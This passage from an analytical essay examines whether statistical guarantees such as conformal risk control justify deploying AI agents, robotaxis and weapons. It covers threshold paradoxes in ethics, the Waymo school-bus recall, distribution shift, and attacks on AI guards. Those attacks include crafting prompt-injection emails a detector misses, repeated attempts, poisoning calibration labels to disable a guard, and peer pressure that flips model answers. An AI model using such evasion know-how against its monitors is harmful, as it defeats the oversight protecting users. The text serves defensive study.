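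One reply is to apply the threshold to everything a person does, so that the first shot uses up most of the permitted risk. Huemer (2010) objects in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk* that this would rule out criminal courts. Suppose courts convict only when the chance of innocence is at most 0.01 percent, a thousandth of the 10 percent threshold. After just over 1,050 convictions at that level of doubt, the chance of having punished an innocent person would exceed the threshold. If each juror had a separate risk allowance instead, the evidence needed to convict a defendant would depend on which trials the jurors had sat on before.

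Aboodi, Borer and Enoch replied in 2008 that the threshold view still holds if the prohibition rests on what each individual is entitled to object to. Each skier can object to an 8 percent risk of being shot while innocent. No skier faces the combined risk of 15.4 percent, so nobody can object to the pair of shots because of it. This reply suits duties owed separately to each person, as a duty to assess each claimant's case would be.

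Huemer shows what a rule of this kind can cost. Suppose a soldier can end a war, and save many more lives than it costs, in any of these ways:

- shooting one man who has a 10.1 percent chance of being an innocent civilian;
- bombing a building with 500 people inside, when there is a 10 percent chance that all of them are innocent and a 90 percent chance that none are;
- destroying one of ten cities, chosen at random, each with a million innocent inhabitants.

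A threshold of 10 percent per person forbids shooting the one man but permits the bombing, which would kill 50 innocent people in expectation, and the destruction of a city, which is certain to kill a million. A defender could add a separate limit on total harm, which a population-level guarantee could help enforce, but the prohibition would then no longer depend only on what individuals can object to. The per-person rule also does not solve the original problem when two acts put the same person at risk.

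Tarsney proposes judging each choice separately and not applying the threshold to the combination. Both shots are then permitted, even if you are skilled enough to hit both skiers with a single bullet, because you are still making two choices. But if you can only shoot both or neither, you face one choice with a 15.4 percent risk, which is forbidden. Whether you may kill the same two people with the same bullet would therefore depend on whether you could also have shot just one of them. Tarsney admits that this is very counterintuitive.

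The distinction seems less strange when applied to AI agents. An operator who deploys an agent for 1,000 actions and can't intervene makes one choice, which carries the combined risk of all 1,000. If the operator can stop individual actions, they make up to 1,000 choices. Anyone who believes each decision calls for its own judgment already thinks this difference matters, although being able to intervene is not the same as considering each case.

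Huemer prefers to give up absolute prohibitions. If violating a right counts heavily but not infinitely, a 1 percent risk of violating it counts a hundredth as much, and the risks from many acts add up. The paradox disappears, but a large enough benefit could justify knowingly killing an innocent person. Tarsney thinks such a view loses much of what distinguishes it from consequentialism.

The paradox concerns duties to avoid a result. Under an obligation of conduct, an official who makes every check that care requires in 1,000 cases has met all 1,000 duties, even if ten decisions turn out to be wrong. But an operator who expects ten serious harms from 1,000 decisions has more reason to pay for better checks than one who expects a hundredth of a harm from a single decision, so the scale of use can increase the care owed in each case.

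### Whether each person's prospects can justify a policy

Contractualism, a moral theory developed mainly by the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, holds that an act is right only if it can be justified to every individual. It compares the strongest complaints individuals could make and does not add up the complaints of many people. Under this theory, killing one man to spare ten million people a slight discomfort is wrong because his complaint is much stronger than any of theirs.

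Contractualists disagree about risk. On the *ex ante* view, a person's complaint depends on their prospects before anyone knows who will be harmed. On the *ex post* view, it depends on the harm someone can be expected to suffer. *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (Rüger, 2018) explains the dispute with an example from Johann Frick, a leading defender of the ex ante view. A virus will kill a million children unless they are vaccinated. One vaccine saves them all but paralyses one of each child's legs. Another gives each child an independent 99.9 percent chance of full health and a 0.1 percent chance of death.

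Suppose a life in full health is worth 10 and a life with a paralysed leg is worth 8. The risky vaccine gives each child an expected value of 0.999 × 10 = 9.99, which is more than 8, so it is better for every child beforehand, and Frick would choose it. Parents who cared only about their own child would do the same. But about 1,000 children will die, and on the ex post view, the complaint of a child who dies outweighs that of any child with a paralysed leg.

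The ex ante view ignores correlation. Another vaccine might have a 0.1 percent chance of failing for all million children at once. Each child's prospects would be the same as with the risky vaccine, so the ex ante view would treat the two as equally good. The ex post view may even favour the vaccine that could fail for everyone. Endörfer (2025), in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, calls a harm foreseeable when it is nearly certain that at least one person will suffer it. Both vaccines have an expected toll of 1,000 deaths, but only the risky vaccine's scattered deaths are foreseeable by this test.

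Rüger objects that the ex ante view gives too much weight to ignorance about who will be harmed. In his example, a villain holds 26 hostages in glass boxes and will either shoot the one in the weakest box, who will die, or shoot at the other 25, who will survive with disfiguring injuries. If you can see who is in the weakest box, contractualism tells you to save that person. If the boxes are opaque, each hostage has a 1 in 26 chance of being in the weakest one. Suppose an unharmed life is worth 10, a disfigured life 9.5 and death 0. Each hostage's expected value is then about 9.62 if the villain kills one person and 9.52 if he injures 25. The ex ante view therefore favours the killing, and Rüger sees no reason why making the boxes opaque should change which option is right.

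Endörfer objects to how the ex ante view treats compensation for people who are injured. Suppose ten million people who never fly live under flight paths, and each has a one in a million chance of a severe injury from falling debris. About ten of them will be injured. The ex post view seems to forbid air travel, which few people would accept. The ex ante view permits it, but Endörfer argues that it can justify only compensation discounted by the unlikelihood of the injury. If a lost arm called for $1 million, each person would be owed $1 for the risk, and anyone who lost an arm would have no claim to the rest. Endörfer thinks the ex post view can be made less restrictive by requiring compensation for the harm people actually suffer.

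Some philosophers look for a position between these views. Suikkanen, in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, counts both the harm people suffer and the risks they have to live under. *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* proposes discounting complaints by objective risk, which depends on the facts, rather than by risk as it appears to someone with limited information. The distinction could matter a great deal for faulty software. Before anyone discovers the surname fault, every claimant seems to face a 1 percent risk. In fact, claimants who have changed their surname are certain to be misjudged, and the fault poses no risk to the others.

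Frick's own view also allows for individual checks. Rüger reports that Frick considers a vaccine that is certain to fail for some children, whom doctors could identify only with a very expensive test. Frick would permit the vaccine because there are justifiable limits on what anyone must spend to learn more about each child. An agency that could find its mistakes with a cheap check does not seem able to use that defence, even if its system improves every claimant's prospects.

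### Robotaxis and stopped school buses

Drivers in the United States generally have to stop when a school bus ahead has stopped with its red lights flashing, however safely they have driven before. A fleet of robotaxis could crash less often per mile than human drivers and still break this rule, because a car can pass a stopped bus without hitting anyone, and a crash rate doesn't count those violations. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, reported no collisions when it recalled its software over this problem, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query into whether Waymo's software fix stopped its...*

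The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, began investigating Waymo in October 2025. A video from Atlanta had shown a Waymo car going around a stopped school bus while the bus's lights were flashing and its stop arm was out (Bot Mutiny, *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix*, 2026). Schools in Austin recorded 19 violations and schools in Atlanta recorded six (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*, 2026).

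Waymo filed a recall on December 10, 2025, covering 3,067 cars, according to Wilson's *Waymo under NHTSA recall query for school bus* (2026). Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that the defect could cause a car to slow down or stop for a school bus and then pass it. The recall dealt with what the software did at stopped buses, so a low crash rate elsewhere would not have removed the need for it. When a human driver passes a bus, a fine may correct that one driver. Because Waymo's cars shared a fault, one update could reach all of them, but an inadequate update would also affect them all.

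Waymo told NHTSA that it had updated every affected car by November 17, 2025, but the reports continued. On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 Waymo cars to examine whether the update was adequate and what caused the later incidents. It has not concluded that the update failed. Bot Mutiny reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after the update. Waymo says it has received no school bus citations since March 2026.

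The timing of the incidents doesn't show whether the update worked, because NHTSA's first investigation covered only a few weeks before the update and about a year after it. Suppose Waymo's cars had passed 20 of the 10,000 stopped buses they met before the update, and 30 of the 60,000 they met afterwards. Most of the violations would have come after the update, even though the violation rate fell from 0.2 to 0.05 percent. To judge the update, NHTSA needs to know how many stopped buses the cars met. The violation rate at those buses would be much better evidence than a crash rate over all miles.

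A lower violation rate would not excuse the remaining 30 violations, because the duty to stop applies at every bus. But it would help show whether Waymo had taken reasonable care in repairing the software. Until Waymo can show that the repair works, reasonable care might also require keeping its cars off streets where school buses are picking up children, much as Trumbull's commander keeps a drone away from schools.

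## What happens when conditions change after testing

After Waymo updated its software, the violation rates measured before the update no longer applied to the cars on the road. A population-level guarantee can also become outdated when the system itself hasn't changed. If a bank redesigns its app or a clinic starts to see older patients, the new cases no longer come from the same source as the calibration set. Statisticians call this *distribution shift*.

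### Where the proof needs exchangeability

The proof of conformal risk control uses a threshold at which the average loss over all n + 1 cases (the n calibration cases and the new one) is at most α, wherever the cases come from. The proof needs exchangeability only to treat the new case as equally likely to be any of the n + 1.

The phone agent's guard was calibrated on 999 actions with a budget of 1 percent. Its threshold lets through 9 harmful calibration actions, so one more among 1,000 would still be within the budget. Suppose the bank then releases an app on which the guard fails to recognise any harmful transfer. The average over the 999 old actions and any single new one is still at most 1 percent, even if the new one is certain to do harm. But the new action is no longer exchangeable with the old ones, so that average doesn't limit its risk.

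### How much a shift can add to the risk

*Total variation distance* measures how far apart two sources of cases are. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two sources give to the same event, and it runs from 0 for identical sources to 1 for sources with nothing in common. If the calibration cases come independently from one source and the new case comes independently from another, then

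risk in use ≤ α + B × d,

where B is the largest possible loss and d is the distance. The worst possible shift of size d replaces harmless cases with cases that have the largest loss, which adds B × d to the expected loss.

With a target of 1 percent, a largest loss of 1 and a distance of 0.1, the limit is 0.01 + 1 × 0.1 = 0.11. An agent that was supposed to average at most 100 harmful actions in 10,000 may now average as many as 1,100. This happens if a tenth of its actions, all previously harmless, are replaced by a new kind that is always harmful and always gets past the guard.

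Angelopoulos and colleagues prove a more general bound that also covers calibration cases from different sources. But it adds up the distances between the new case and each calibration case. With 999 calibration cases at a distance of 0.1 each, the sum is 99.9, so the bound rules nothing out.

Operators usually don't know the distance. Even a distance of 0.01 doubles the limit to 2 percent, and a shift that small is hard to notice. If one in every 100 actions is of a new kind, the next 50 actions have a 60 percent chance of including none. If designers have enough labelled cases from the new source to measure the distance well, they could calibrate on those cases instead.

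The distance can also exaggerate the danger. If a phone switches to dark mode, every screenshot differs from those in the calibration set. The distance between old and new screenshots is then 1, although the guard may work as well as before. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, show that the guarantee depends on how the model's errors change, so a change that doesn't affect the errors doesn't weaken it. But someone has to observe outcomes to learn how the errors have changed.

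### Giving the old cases new weights

*Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) deals with changes in the mix of cases. Suppose payments were 10 percent of the calibration actions but are 40 percent of what the agent does now. The method gives each calibration payment a weight of 40 / 10 = 4 and every other calibration action a weight of 60 / 90, or about 0.67. Each weight is a *likelihood ratio*, the share of that kind of case in current use divided by its share in calibration.

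In the version for conformal risk control, the designers choose the least cautious threshold at which

(w₁L₁ + … + wₙLₙ + wB) / (w₁ + … + wₙ + w) ≤ α,

where w₁, …, wₙ are the weights of the calibration cases and w is the weight of the new case. A harmful payment that gets past the guard now counts four times as much as it did before.

Tibshirani and colleagues tried this on 1,503 measurements of noise from aircraft wing sections, with a target of 90 percent coverage. Averaged over 5,000 random splits of the data, coverage was 90.2 percent on ordinary test cases. It fell to 82.2 percent when they changed the mix of test cases, and using the exact weights raised it to 90.8 percent.

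Weighting makes a calibration set behave like a smaller one. Its *effective sample size* is the square of the sum of the weights, divided by the sum of their squares. If 1,000 calibration actions include 100 payments with a weight of 4 each and 900 other actions with a weight of 0.67 each, the effective sample size is about 500. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) warns that coverage can then vary much more from one calibration set to another.

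The method assumes that only the mix of cases has changed and that each kind of case is as risky as before. If the bank stops reversing mistaken transfers, the same tap on the same screen can do more harm, and weighting the old cases won't reveal it. The designers must also know the likelihood ratios or estimate them accurately from a large number of new cases, though these don't need labels. Weights also can't make up for a kind of case that is missing from the calibration set.

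*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* uses similar weights when outcomes become more or less common, as when a disease spreads. This version assumes the data the software receives about patients with the disease look the same as before.

Designers often know only that recent cases resemble the next one more than older cases do. Barber and colleagues' method lets designers set the weights in advance, for instance by multiplying the weight by 0.99 for each step into the past. If the cases are independent, the loss of coverage is at most twice the weighted average distance between the past cases and the next one.

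If the distance grows by 0.0002 with each step into the past, it averages about 0.1 over 999 equally weighted cases, and ranges meant to miss 10 percent of outcomes could miss up to 30 percent. The declining weights reduce the average distance to about 0.02 and the maximum miss rate to about 14 percent, but the 999 cases then count as only about 200. Setting every weight to zero would remove the loss of coverage, but the range would then have to include every possible outcome.

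On records of Australian electricity use, ordinary conformal prediction fell far below its 90 percent target for a long stretch, while the weighted version stayed close to it. *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) extends the approach to other losses. Designers using either version have to assume that conditions change slowly. If the bank replaces its app overnight, all 999 calibration cases come from the old app, so the most recent ones are no better a guide than the rest.

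### Correcting the threshold after each outcome

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, make no assumption about how the cases change. They adjust the method after each prediction instead. Let α be the target miss rate and αₜ the miss rate that the method aims for on prediction t. The update is

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ),

where errₜ is 1 if prediction t missed and 0 if it didn't, and γ sets the size of the adjustment. Gibbs and Candès use 0.005. With a target of 10 percent, each miss lowers αₜ by 0.45 percentage points, which makes the next range wider. Each success raises it by 0.05 points, so nine successes cancel one miss.

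The long-run guarantee follows because αₜ can't go far outside the range from 0 to 1. Below 0, the method predicts a range that includes every outcome, so the next prediction can't miss and αₜ rises again. Above 1, the range is empty, so the next prediction must miss and αₜ falls. Each miss beyond the expected share pushes αₜ down, so these extra misses can't go on accumulating. After T predictions,

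|observed miss rate − α| ≤ (max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (Tγ).

If α₁ is 10 percent, the right-hand side is 181 / T. The observed rate may still be off by up to 10 percentage points after 1,810 predictions, and by up to 1 point after 18,100.

This bound allows a long run of consecutive errors. Suppose the first 800 cases are easy and every prediction succeeds. The update raises αₜ after each success, so by then αₜ has gone from 10 to 50 percent and the ranges are much narrower. If conditions then change suddenly, the next 112 predictions could all miss before αₜ drops below 0. The miss rate over all 912 predictions would be 12.3 percent, close to the target.

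Gibbs and Candès tested the method on forecasts of how much share prices would vary. A fixed threshold failed for the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis, while the adjusted threshold kept coverage near the 90 percent target. But they measured coverage over windows of 500 trading days, about two years, so a bad week would barely affect the result.

Later work shortens the delay without removing it. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022), the sequel to that paper, also bounds errors over shorter periods. It states that the earlier short-term result needed assumptions that nobody can reasonably expect to hold in practice. *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) makes the ranges adapt faster, but its guarantee still applies to the long run.

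*Conformal Decision Theory* (Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2023) applies a similar update directly to decisions, such as how much room a robot gives to pedestrians. The operator needs a setting that reliably keeps the risk low, and has to observe the loss after each decision. In the paper's simulations, the robot collided with people when the adjustments were too small. The bound also covers only the average over the whole history. The robot becomes more careful after it has come too close to someone, so the adjustment doesn't protect that person from the initial risk.

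### When the agent causes the shift

Conditions can change because of the agent itself. If designers retrain it to finish more tasks, it will take actions that the old version seldom took, so the old version's record no longer represents it. People may also respond to what an agent does, so an email agent that starts answering sales messages will probably receive more of them. A guard can also cause a shift, because an agent that can't make a payment one way may try another way that didn't appear in any calibration run.

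Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, address the part of this problem that designers can calculate. A *policy* gives the probability of each action in each situation. Designers may not know what an action will lead to, but they can often calculate how likely the old and new policies are to choose it. The method has four steps:

1. Start with an old policy whose risk is acceptable, and record its actions and their losses.
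2. For each possible action, divide its probability under the new policy by its probability under the old one.
3. Cap this ratio at a limit β, and rescale the probabilities so that they add up to 1.
4. Start with a very small β, which practically reproduces the old policy, and raise it for as long as the reweighted record, with an allowance for the unseen case, stays within the target.

Suppose that in 1 percent of cases the old policy pays an unfamiliar account without asking, and that the new policy would do so in 30 percent. A β of 5 caps that rate at 5 percent before rescaling, because the old record contains too few such payments to support a large increase.

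Prinster and colleagues prove that the expected loss is at most α plus a term that depends on how much β would change if one calibration case were different. The theorem assumes exact weights, but computing these would take too long, so in practice they use estimated weights.

In one experiment, a small language model proposed sequences for a problem that imitates the design of biological molecules. Without the method, more than 80 percent of its proposals soon broke the constraints. With it, the violation rate followed the chosen limit. The method also slightly improved the best designs, but only with limits above 60 percent. A limit that high may be acceptable when a violation wastes one computer test, but an operator who owes a duty to each customer could hardly accept it.

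The guarantee is an average over situations, and Prinster and colleagues acknowledge that it is less informative about whether a particular action is safe in a particular situation. It also assumes that situations keep coming from the same source, so it does not cover the email agent whose replies change its inbox. *CAS* (2026), a method for search agents, uses Gibbs and Candès's update because the agent's policy keeps changing. The update avoids that assumption, but its guarantee again holds only over the long run.

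### Two methods for agents in changing conditions

Agents rely on search engines, databases and other tools that can change without notice. *ToolChain-CRC* (Opoku and Banahene, 2026) calibrates on whole runs, as G-CARB does. It scores each step for problems such as weak search results or tool errors, then combines the scores as if the risks were independent. A run with three steps that each score 0.1 therefore scores 1 − 0.9³, or about 0.27. If the run's score is too high, the system abstains, searches again, tries a safer tool or passes the task to a human.

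To allow for drift, they give more weight to calibration runs that resemble the current one. Their bound is the target plus a term equal to the distance between the weighted old runs and the current ones, multiplied by a constant for how quickly risk can change with distance. This works only if runs that look similar on the chosen measures have similar risks. Opoku and Banahene warn that a low drift score can mislead if the measures miss the feature that matters.

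ToolChain-CRC was tested on an agent that answered questions from a public collection of passages, using simple tools and no commercial language model. In the second half of the test, search worked less well and more tasks required a tool. Failed runs that went ahead were supposed to make up at most 8 percent of all tasks. With a threshold calibrated on whole runs but not adjusted for drift, they made up 22.9 percent. ToolChain-CRC kept the share to 5.5 percent by intervening in 86.4 percent of tasks. If the reported figures follow the paper's definition, which counts tasks with an intervention as not failing, about 40 percent of the runs that went ahead failed.

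On another benchmark, Opoku and Banahene estimated how much drift and sampling error could add to the risk after a shift. The typical estimate was 67.5 percentage points, which would raise the allowed risk from the 8 percent target to about 75 percent. The measured risk was only 0.3 percent, but the system had intervened in 97.7 percent of tasks.

Khosravi and Huo designed Conformal Selective Acting, a method for a language model inside one organisation, to control errors throughout the run. They argue that a good average later can't undo an earlier incident. For each candidate threshold, the method keeps an imaginary betting account that starts at 1. Each bet is that the share of wrong answers among those released at that threshold is below α. If the true share is α or more throughout, the probability that the account ever reaches 1 / δ is at most δ, so a large balance is evidence that the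 threshold is safe.

Suppose the limit is 5 percent and the method always bets half a unit for each unit in the account. Each correct answer multiplies the balance by 1.025, and each wrong one multiplies it by 0.525. It takes 122 correct answers in a row to reach 20, the balance required for a δ of 5 percent. One wrong answer cancels about 26 correct ones. Khosravi and Huo vary the size of the bet, and they require a higher balance because they test 15 thresholds at once.

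In 480 streams of questions from eight benchmarks, in fields such as medicine and law, the share of wrong answers never broke the limit. Nor did it in 100 streams from models that kept training during use. Khosravi and Huo then rearranged questions according to the model's confidence to create 16 difficult shifts, with ten streams for each:

| Method | Streams that broke the limit (of 160) | Shifts in which it answered nothing (of 16) |
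|---|---|---|
| Conformal Selective Acting | 0 | 9 |
| Conformal risk control | 36 | 9 |
| Weights for gradual drift (Barber and colleagues) | 99 | 0 |
| Online update (Gibbs and Candès) | 135 | 0 |
| Answering every question | 160 | 0 |

The weights and the online update were not designed to keep errors below a limit at every moment, so these results don't contradict their theorems. Conformal Selective Acting stayed within the limit throughout, but in 9 of the 16 shifts it did so by answering nothing. The paper's conclusion nevertheless describes it as the only method that stayed within the limit and kept answering in every test.

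Its theorem also depends on an assumption about change. If a threshold that used to be safe becomes riskier, the bound grows by the same amount. The bound covers only the errors that the organisation's automatic checker can detect.

### Whether the tests cover the present case

A guarantee can lapse without visible sign. After the bank changes its app, the guard still produces scores and the operator's settings still show a budget of 1 percent. Even if the true harm rate has risen to 11 percent, the next ten actions have a 31 percent chance of doing no harm. An operator who waits for bad results may not notice the change until several people have been harmed.

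Relying on the bound therefore also means claiming that this case is of the kind the tests covered. The bound can't support that claim because the proof assumes it. Someone has to establish it from facts about the case, such as the version of the app and whether the bank can still reverse the transfer. For the same reason, Trumbull's commander can't apply a figure from the desert front to the town.

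Operators can do part of this work in advance, for example by restricting the agent to app versions that appeared in the tests and having a program compare version numbers before each payment. But a person must first decide which differences matter. Dark mode changes how the whole screen looks but may not matter at all, while a new rule on reversing transfers may matter a great deal even if the screen stays the same. The comparison also has to be repeated for each payment, because the bank can change its app or rules between payments.

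Software that detects unfamiliar cases can help when conditions change after testing. But if the only evidence for the detector is its average performance on earlier changes, the operator has to ask whether the present change resembles those, and can't tell that from a better average.

If the operator owes reasonable care, what it could have known matters. An operator that couldn't have learned of the bank's new rule may not be at fault for trusting the guard with the first payment. Once the bank has announced the rule or a customer has complained, relying on the old 1 percent figure no longer shows reasonable care. Canada's prison service was in a similar position with its disputed assessment tools.

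If the operator owes each user an assessment, it has to check that the tests still apply and also consider whether this payment should go to this account.

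## What happens when an adversary chooses the cases

A population-level guarantee averages over cases that arrive by chance, so it offers little protection once someone starts choosing the cases. A bank that redesigns its app may accidentally make an agent's guard less effective, but a thief looks for payments the guard will miss and sends only those.

Suppose a detector scans incoming emails for hidden instructions meant to hijack an email agent. In tests, it misses 100 of 10,000 hostile emails. If an attacker works out what those 100 have in common and sends only emails of that kind, the detector will miss nearly all of them, even though its miss rate on the original 10,000 is still 1 percent.

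The test result estimates E[L(X)], the average loss over emails from the test source. The attacker's success depends on the largest L(x) among the emails they can write, which can be 1 even when the average is 0.01. The bound for drifting conditions doesn't help either. If all the attacker's emails come from a group that makes up 1 percent of the test source, the distance between the two sources is 0.99, so the bound allows a risk of 0.01 + 0.99 = 1.

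### Repeated attempts

An attacker can also succeed without understanding the detector. If each new email has an independent 1 percent chance of getting through, 69 attempts give an even chance of at least one success, and 300 give a 95 percent chance. A fixed detector always classifies the same email the same way, so the attacker can send the successful one to everyone who uses that detector. If the attacker finds that email after 300 attempts and sends it to 10,000 people, the detector will have missed about 97 percent of everything the attacker sent.

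Operators can limit the number of attempts. If the system blocks a sender after three emails, the attacker's chance of success falls to about 3 percent. But this fails if the attacker can return under another name or practise on a private copy of the detector. The bound on the miss rate is the same in all these situations.

### Guarantees against limited manipulation

Defenders can assume a limit on how far an attacker may alter an input and prepare for the worst alteration within that limit, since they can't list every possible attack. *Adversarially Robust Conformal Prediction* (Gendler, Weng and colleagues, 2022) brought this idea to conformal prediction. Its guarantee holds for any attack algorithm, as long as the altered image stays within a distance ε of the original, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixel values.

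The method has three steps:

1. The software adds random noise to many copies of the image and combines their scores into one smoothed score for each possible answer.
2. Two similar images have similar noisy copies, so their smoothed scores can't differ by much. If the noise has a standard deviation of σ, moving the image by ε changes a score by at most ε / σ.
3. The designers raise the cut-off by ε / σ, an adjustment that *Provably Robust Conformal Prediction with Improved Efficiency* (2024) sets out in detail.

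With σ at 0.5 and ε at 0.125, the cut-off rises by 0.25. An attacker can raise the true answer's score by at most that much, so if the true answer was on the list for the original image at the old cut-off, it is also on the list for the altered image at the new one.

Angelopoulos and colleagues proposed an equivalent for conformal risk control. The designers replace the loss on each calibration case with the largest loss that any permitted alteration could cause. If B(X) is the set of permitted versions of a case X, the guarantee becomes

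E[max L(x̃)] ≤ α, where the maximum is over every x̃ in B(X).

The guarantee takes the worst alteration of each case and then averages over cases, so the attacker may choose the alteration, but the cases must be drawn at random. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) states this assumption explicitly. Suppose that for 1 percent of a bank's customers, some permitted alteration would get a fraudulent payment past the guard. The system meets a 1 percent limit, but a thief who can identify those customers will succeed every time.

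### What the protection costs

The permitted alterations are often tiny. If each colour value runs from 0 to 1, turning one pixel from black to white moves an image by √3, or about 1.73. The largest distance Zargarbashi and colleagues tested on photographs was 0.75. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) proves that designers who know only how a classifier behaves under this kind of noise can guarantee its answers within such a distance and no further.

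Even this much protection can make a system very cautious. *Verifiably Robust Conformal Prediction* (2024) notes that other researchers had to repair Gendler and colleagues' guarantee, and that the repaired method often lists every possible answer. Later researchers have tried to reduce this caution. *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks* (2025) uses networks whose design limits how much their output can change when the input changes slightly.

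Zargarbashi and colleagues start from a method that certifies an answer only if no permitted alteration could change it. That takes about 2,000 runs of the model for each image, so they calibrate a cheap check that needs one run to decide whether to approve an answer. Its guarantee is that at most 5 percent of inputs, on average, will have an answer that an attacker has changed and the check has approved. They also tested it on a model that sorts news texts into four topics. The attacker may change a few *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words:

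| Tokens the attacker may change | Texts the full method certifies | Texts the cheap check approves |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.5% | 100% |
| 1 | 89.3% | 70.7% |
| 2 | 77.9% | 45.2% |
| 3 | 61.8% | 23.9% |
| 4 | 38.8% | 10.3% |
| 5 | 14.6% | 4.5% |

The faster check covers only inserted tokens, while the full method also covers deleted and replaced ones. At five tokens, the faster check approves 4.5 percent of the texts. The guarantee limits wrong approvals to 5 percent of all texts, so it would hold even if every approval were wrong. Zargarbashi and colleagues suggest using the faster check for tasks that can tolerate some errors, such as auditing large datasets or deciding when to run the full method.

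The single-copy check also relies on keeping its noise secret until the attacker has committed to an input. *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust* (2025), which uses a single noisy copy in a similar way, warns that an adversary can break the guarantee if the noise is fixed. Drawing fresh noise for every input solves that problem but gives a persistent attacker another chance with each attempt.

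Qian and Xing (2025), in *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks*, apply an attack to the calibration cases before setting the threshold. They find that coverage rises or falls steadily with the strength of this calibration attack, and that a suitable strength keeps coverage near its target for a range of real attacks, though designers still have to guess that range.

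### Poisoned calibration data

All of these methods need honest calibration cases. An attacker who can tamper with those cases can move the threshold without touching the guard.

In the earlier example, 40 of 999 calibration actions were harmful, and a 1 percent budget put the threshold just below the tenth-lowest harmful score. Suppose an attacker gets the nine lowest-scoring harmful actions labelled as harmless. The threshold then moves up to just below the nineteenth-lowest harmful score, and the true risk rises from 1 to 1.9 percent. With 31 false labels, only nine harmful actions remain on record, so the guard stops nothing and 4 percent of the agent's actions are harmful. In both cases, the calculated risk is still 1 percent. An attacker who wanted to disable the agent could instead get the ten lowest-scoring harmless actions labelled as harmful, which would make the guard block almost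 everything.

*Provably Reliable Conformal Prediction Sets in the Presence of Data Poisoning* (2024) limits this damage by dividing the calibration data into parts. Each part produces its own list of possible answers, and the final list contains the answers that appear on enough of these lists. One poisoned case can affect only one part, and therefore only one list. Suppose an answer must appear on more than 25 lists to be included in the final list, and it appears on 31. Five poisoned cases can remove it from at most five lists, which leaves 26, but a sixth could remove it from the final list.

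Each part must also be large enough without its poisoned cases. For a 1 percent error rate and up to five poisoned cases, each part needs at least 104 cases, or 4,160 for 40 parts. The guarantee no longer holds if the attacker poisons more cases than the designers allowed for.

### Attackers who adapt to an agent's defences

A test on a fixed collection of attacks has the same weakness as any other average. It measures how often the guard fails against attacks whose writers had not seen the guard. An attacker who can study the guard's responses will discard the messages it catches. This has happened repeatedly with image classifiers. Zargarbashi and colleagues note that stronger or adaptive attacks have defeated many defences that were supported only by test results, which is why researchers turned to proofs.

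Rahman and colleagues tested a partly adaptive attacker against agents that read emails and web pages. In the strongest setting, the attacker picks the least detectable of several successful messages and uses kinds of attack that were absent from calibration. Rahman and colleagues report that their guard, which has a separate threshold for each role, stayed within its limits. Across eight conditions that differed from calibration, it did so every time, while simplified versions of two other defences did so in 61 and 48 percent of cases on average.

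These results are encouraging, but they concern one kind of attacker. The study excludes attackers who can use a model's internal calculations to refine a message or who can alter the calibration data. Its results for new attacks are measurements, and no proof supports them unless the designers recalibrate. An attacker the study didn't cover could still produce a much higher failure rate.

Pressure from other participants in a discussion can also undermine a guarantee. *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026) exposes language models to peers favouring a different answer. Coverage fell wherever a model's initial confidence had been above the calibrated threshold, and fell most where confidence had been just above the threshold. Qwen changed its answer 76 percent of the time, and Gemma 16 percent. Calibrating each model separately did not restore coverage to the 90 percent target.

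Below the threshold, coverage rose from 13.4 to 23.6 percent, because the models were already confidently wrong and some of them moved back towards the right answer. Averaging over all low-confidence questions therefore understates the attack's effect.

### Deception in war

Armed forces should expect deception. Article 37 of Additional Protocol I permits ruses such as camouflage, decoys and misinformation, and staffs prepare them systematically. NATO's *AJP-3.10.2* (2023) has annexes on the intelligence deception requires, deception techniques and the development of a deception story.

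According to the Federation of American Scientists, a US Army manual distinguishes between deception that increases an enemy's uncertainty and deception that reduces it. The first is meant to delay a decision, and the second to encourage a wrong one. If a weapon holds fire when its confidence is low, an enemy can keep it from firing at all by making everything look ambiguous. That may protect civilians, but it makes the weapon useless. An enemy can also get the weapon to fire with high confidence by making a false target look convincing, and a confidence threshold doesn't protect against that.

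The ICRC argues that hacking, spoofing and countermeasures make autonomous weapons inherently less reliable in war than in peacetime. It therefore expects users to understand how a weapon may respond to tampering and deception in the circumstances of the attack. It compares this to guided bombs, where a commander has to know whether a bomb steers by satellite or by laser, because false signals can mislead satellite guidance and smoke can interfere with laser guidance. The commander could not learn this from the bomb's accuracy on a test range.

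Attackers must also consider deception when they verify a target. Sari cites the expert commentary on the Harvard manual on air and missile warfare, under which attackers should use sources that are up to date and reliable by the standards of sound military practice, and should take account of possible enemy disinformation. The commentary probably carries less authority than the manual's rules. Harvard's Program on Humanitarian Policy and Conflict Research (HPCR, 2014) explains that the full group of experts adopted the rules by consensus in 2009, while selected members drafted the commentary separately.

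People usually guard against a false report by looking for a second source. If a camera and a radar each mistake 1 percent of lorries for rocket launchers, and their errors are independent, both will be wrong about only 1 lorry in 10,000. But an enemy who builds a decoy to fool both sensors can make them fail together. Two matching reports are therefore good evidence only if the same enemy could not easily have arranged both. Sari notes that judging the credibility of intelligence is hard to automate because it depends on qualitative assessments.

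Verification is an obligation of conduct, so a careful commander who falls for a clever decoy has not breached it. But a commander who knows the enemy has been placing decoys along a road has reason to look again before the next strike there, even if the weapon's record is excellent.

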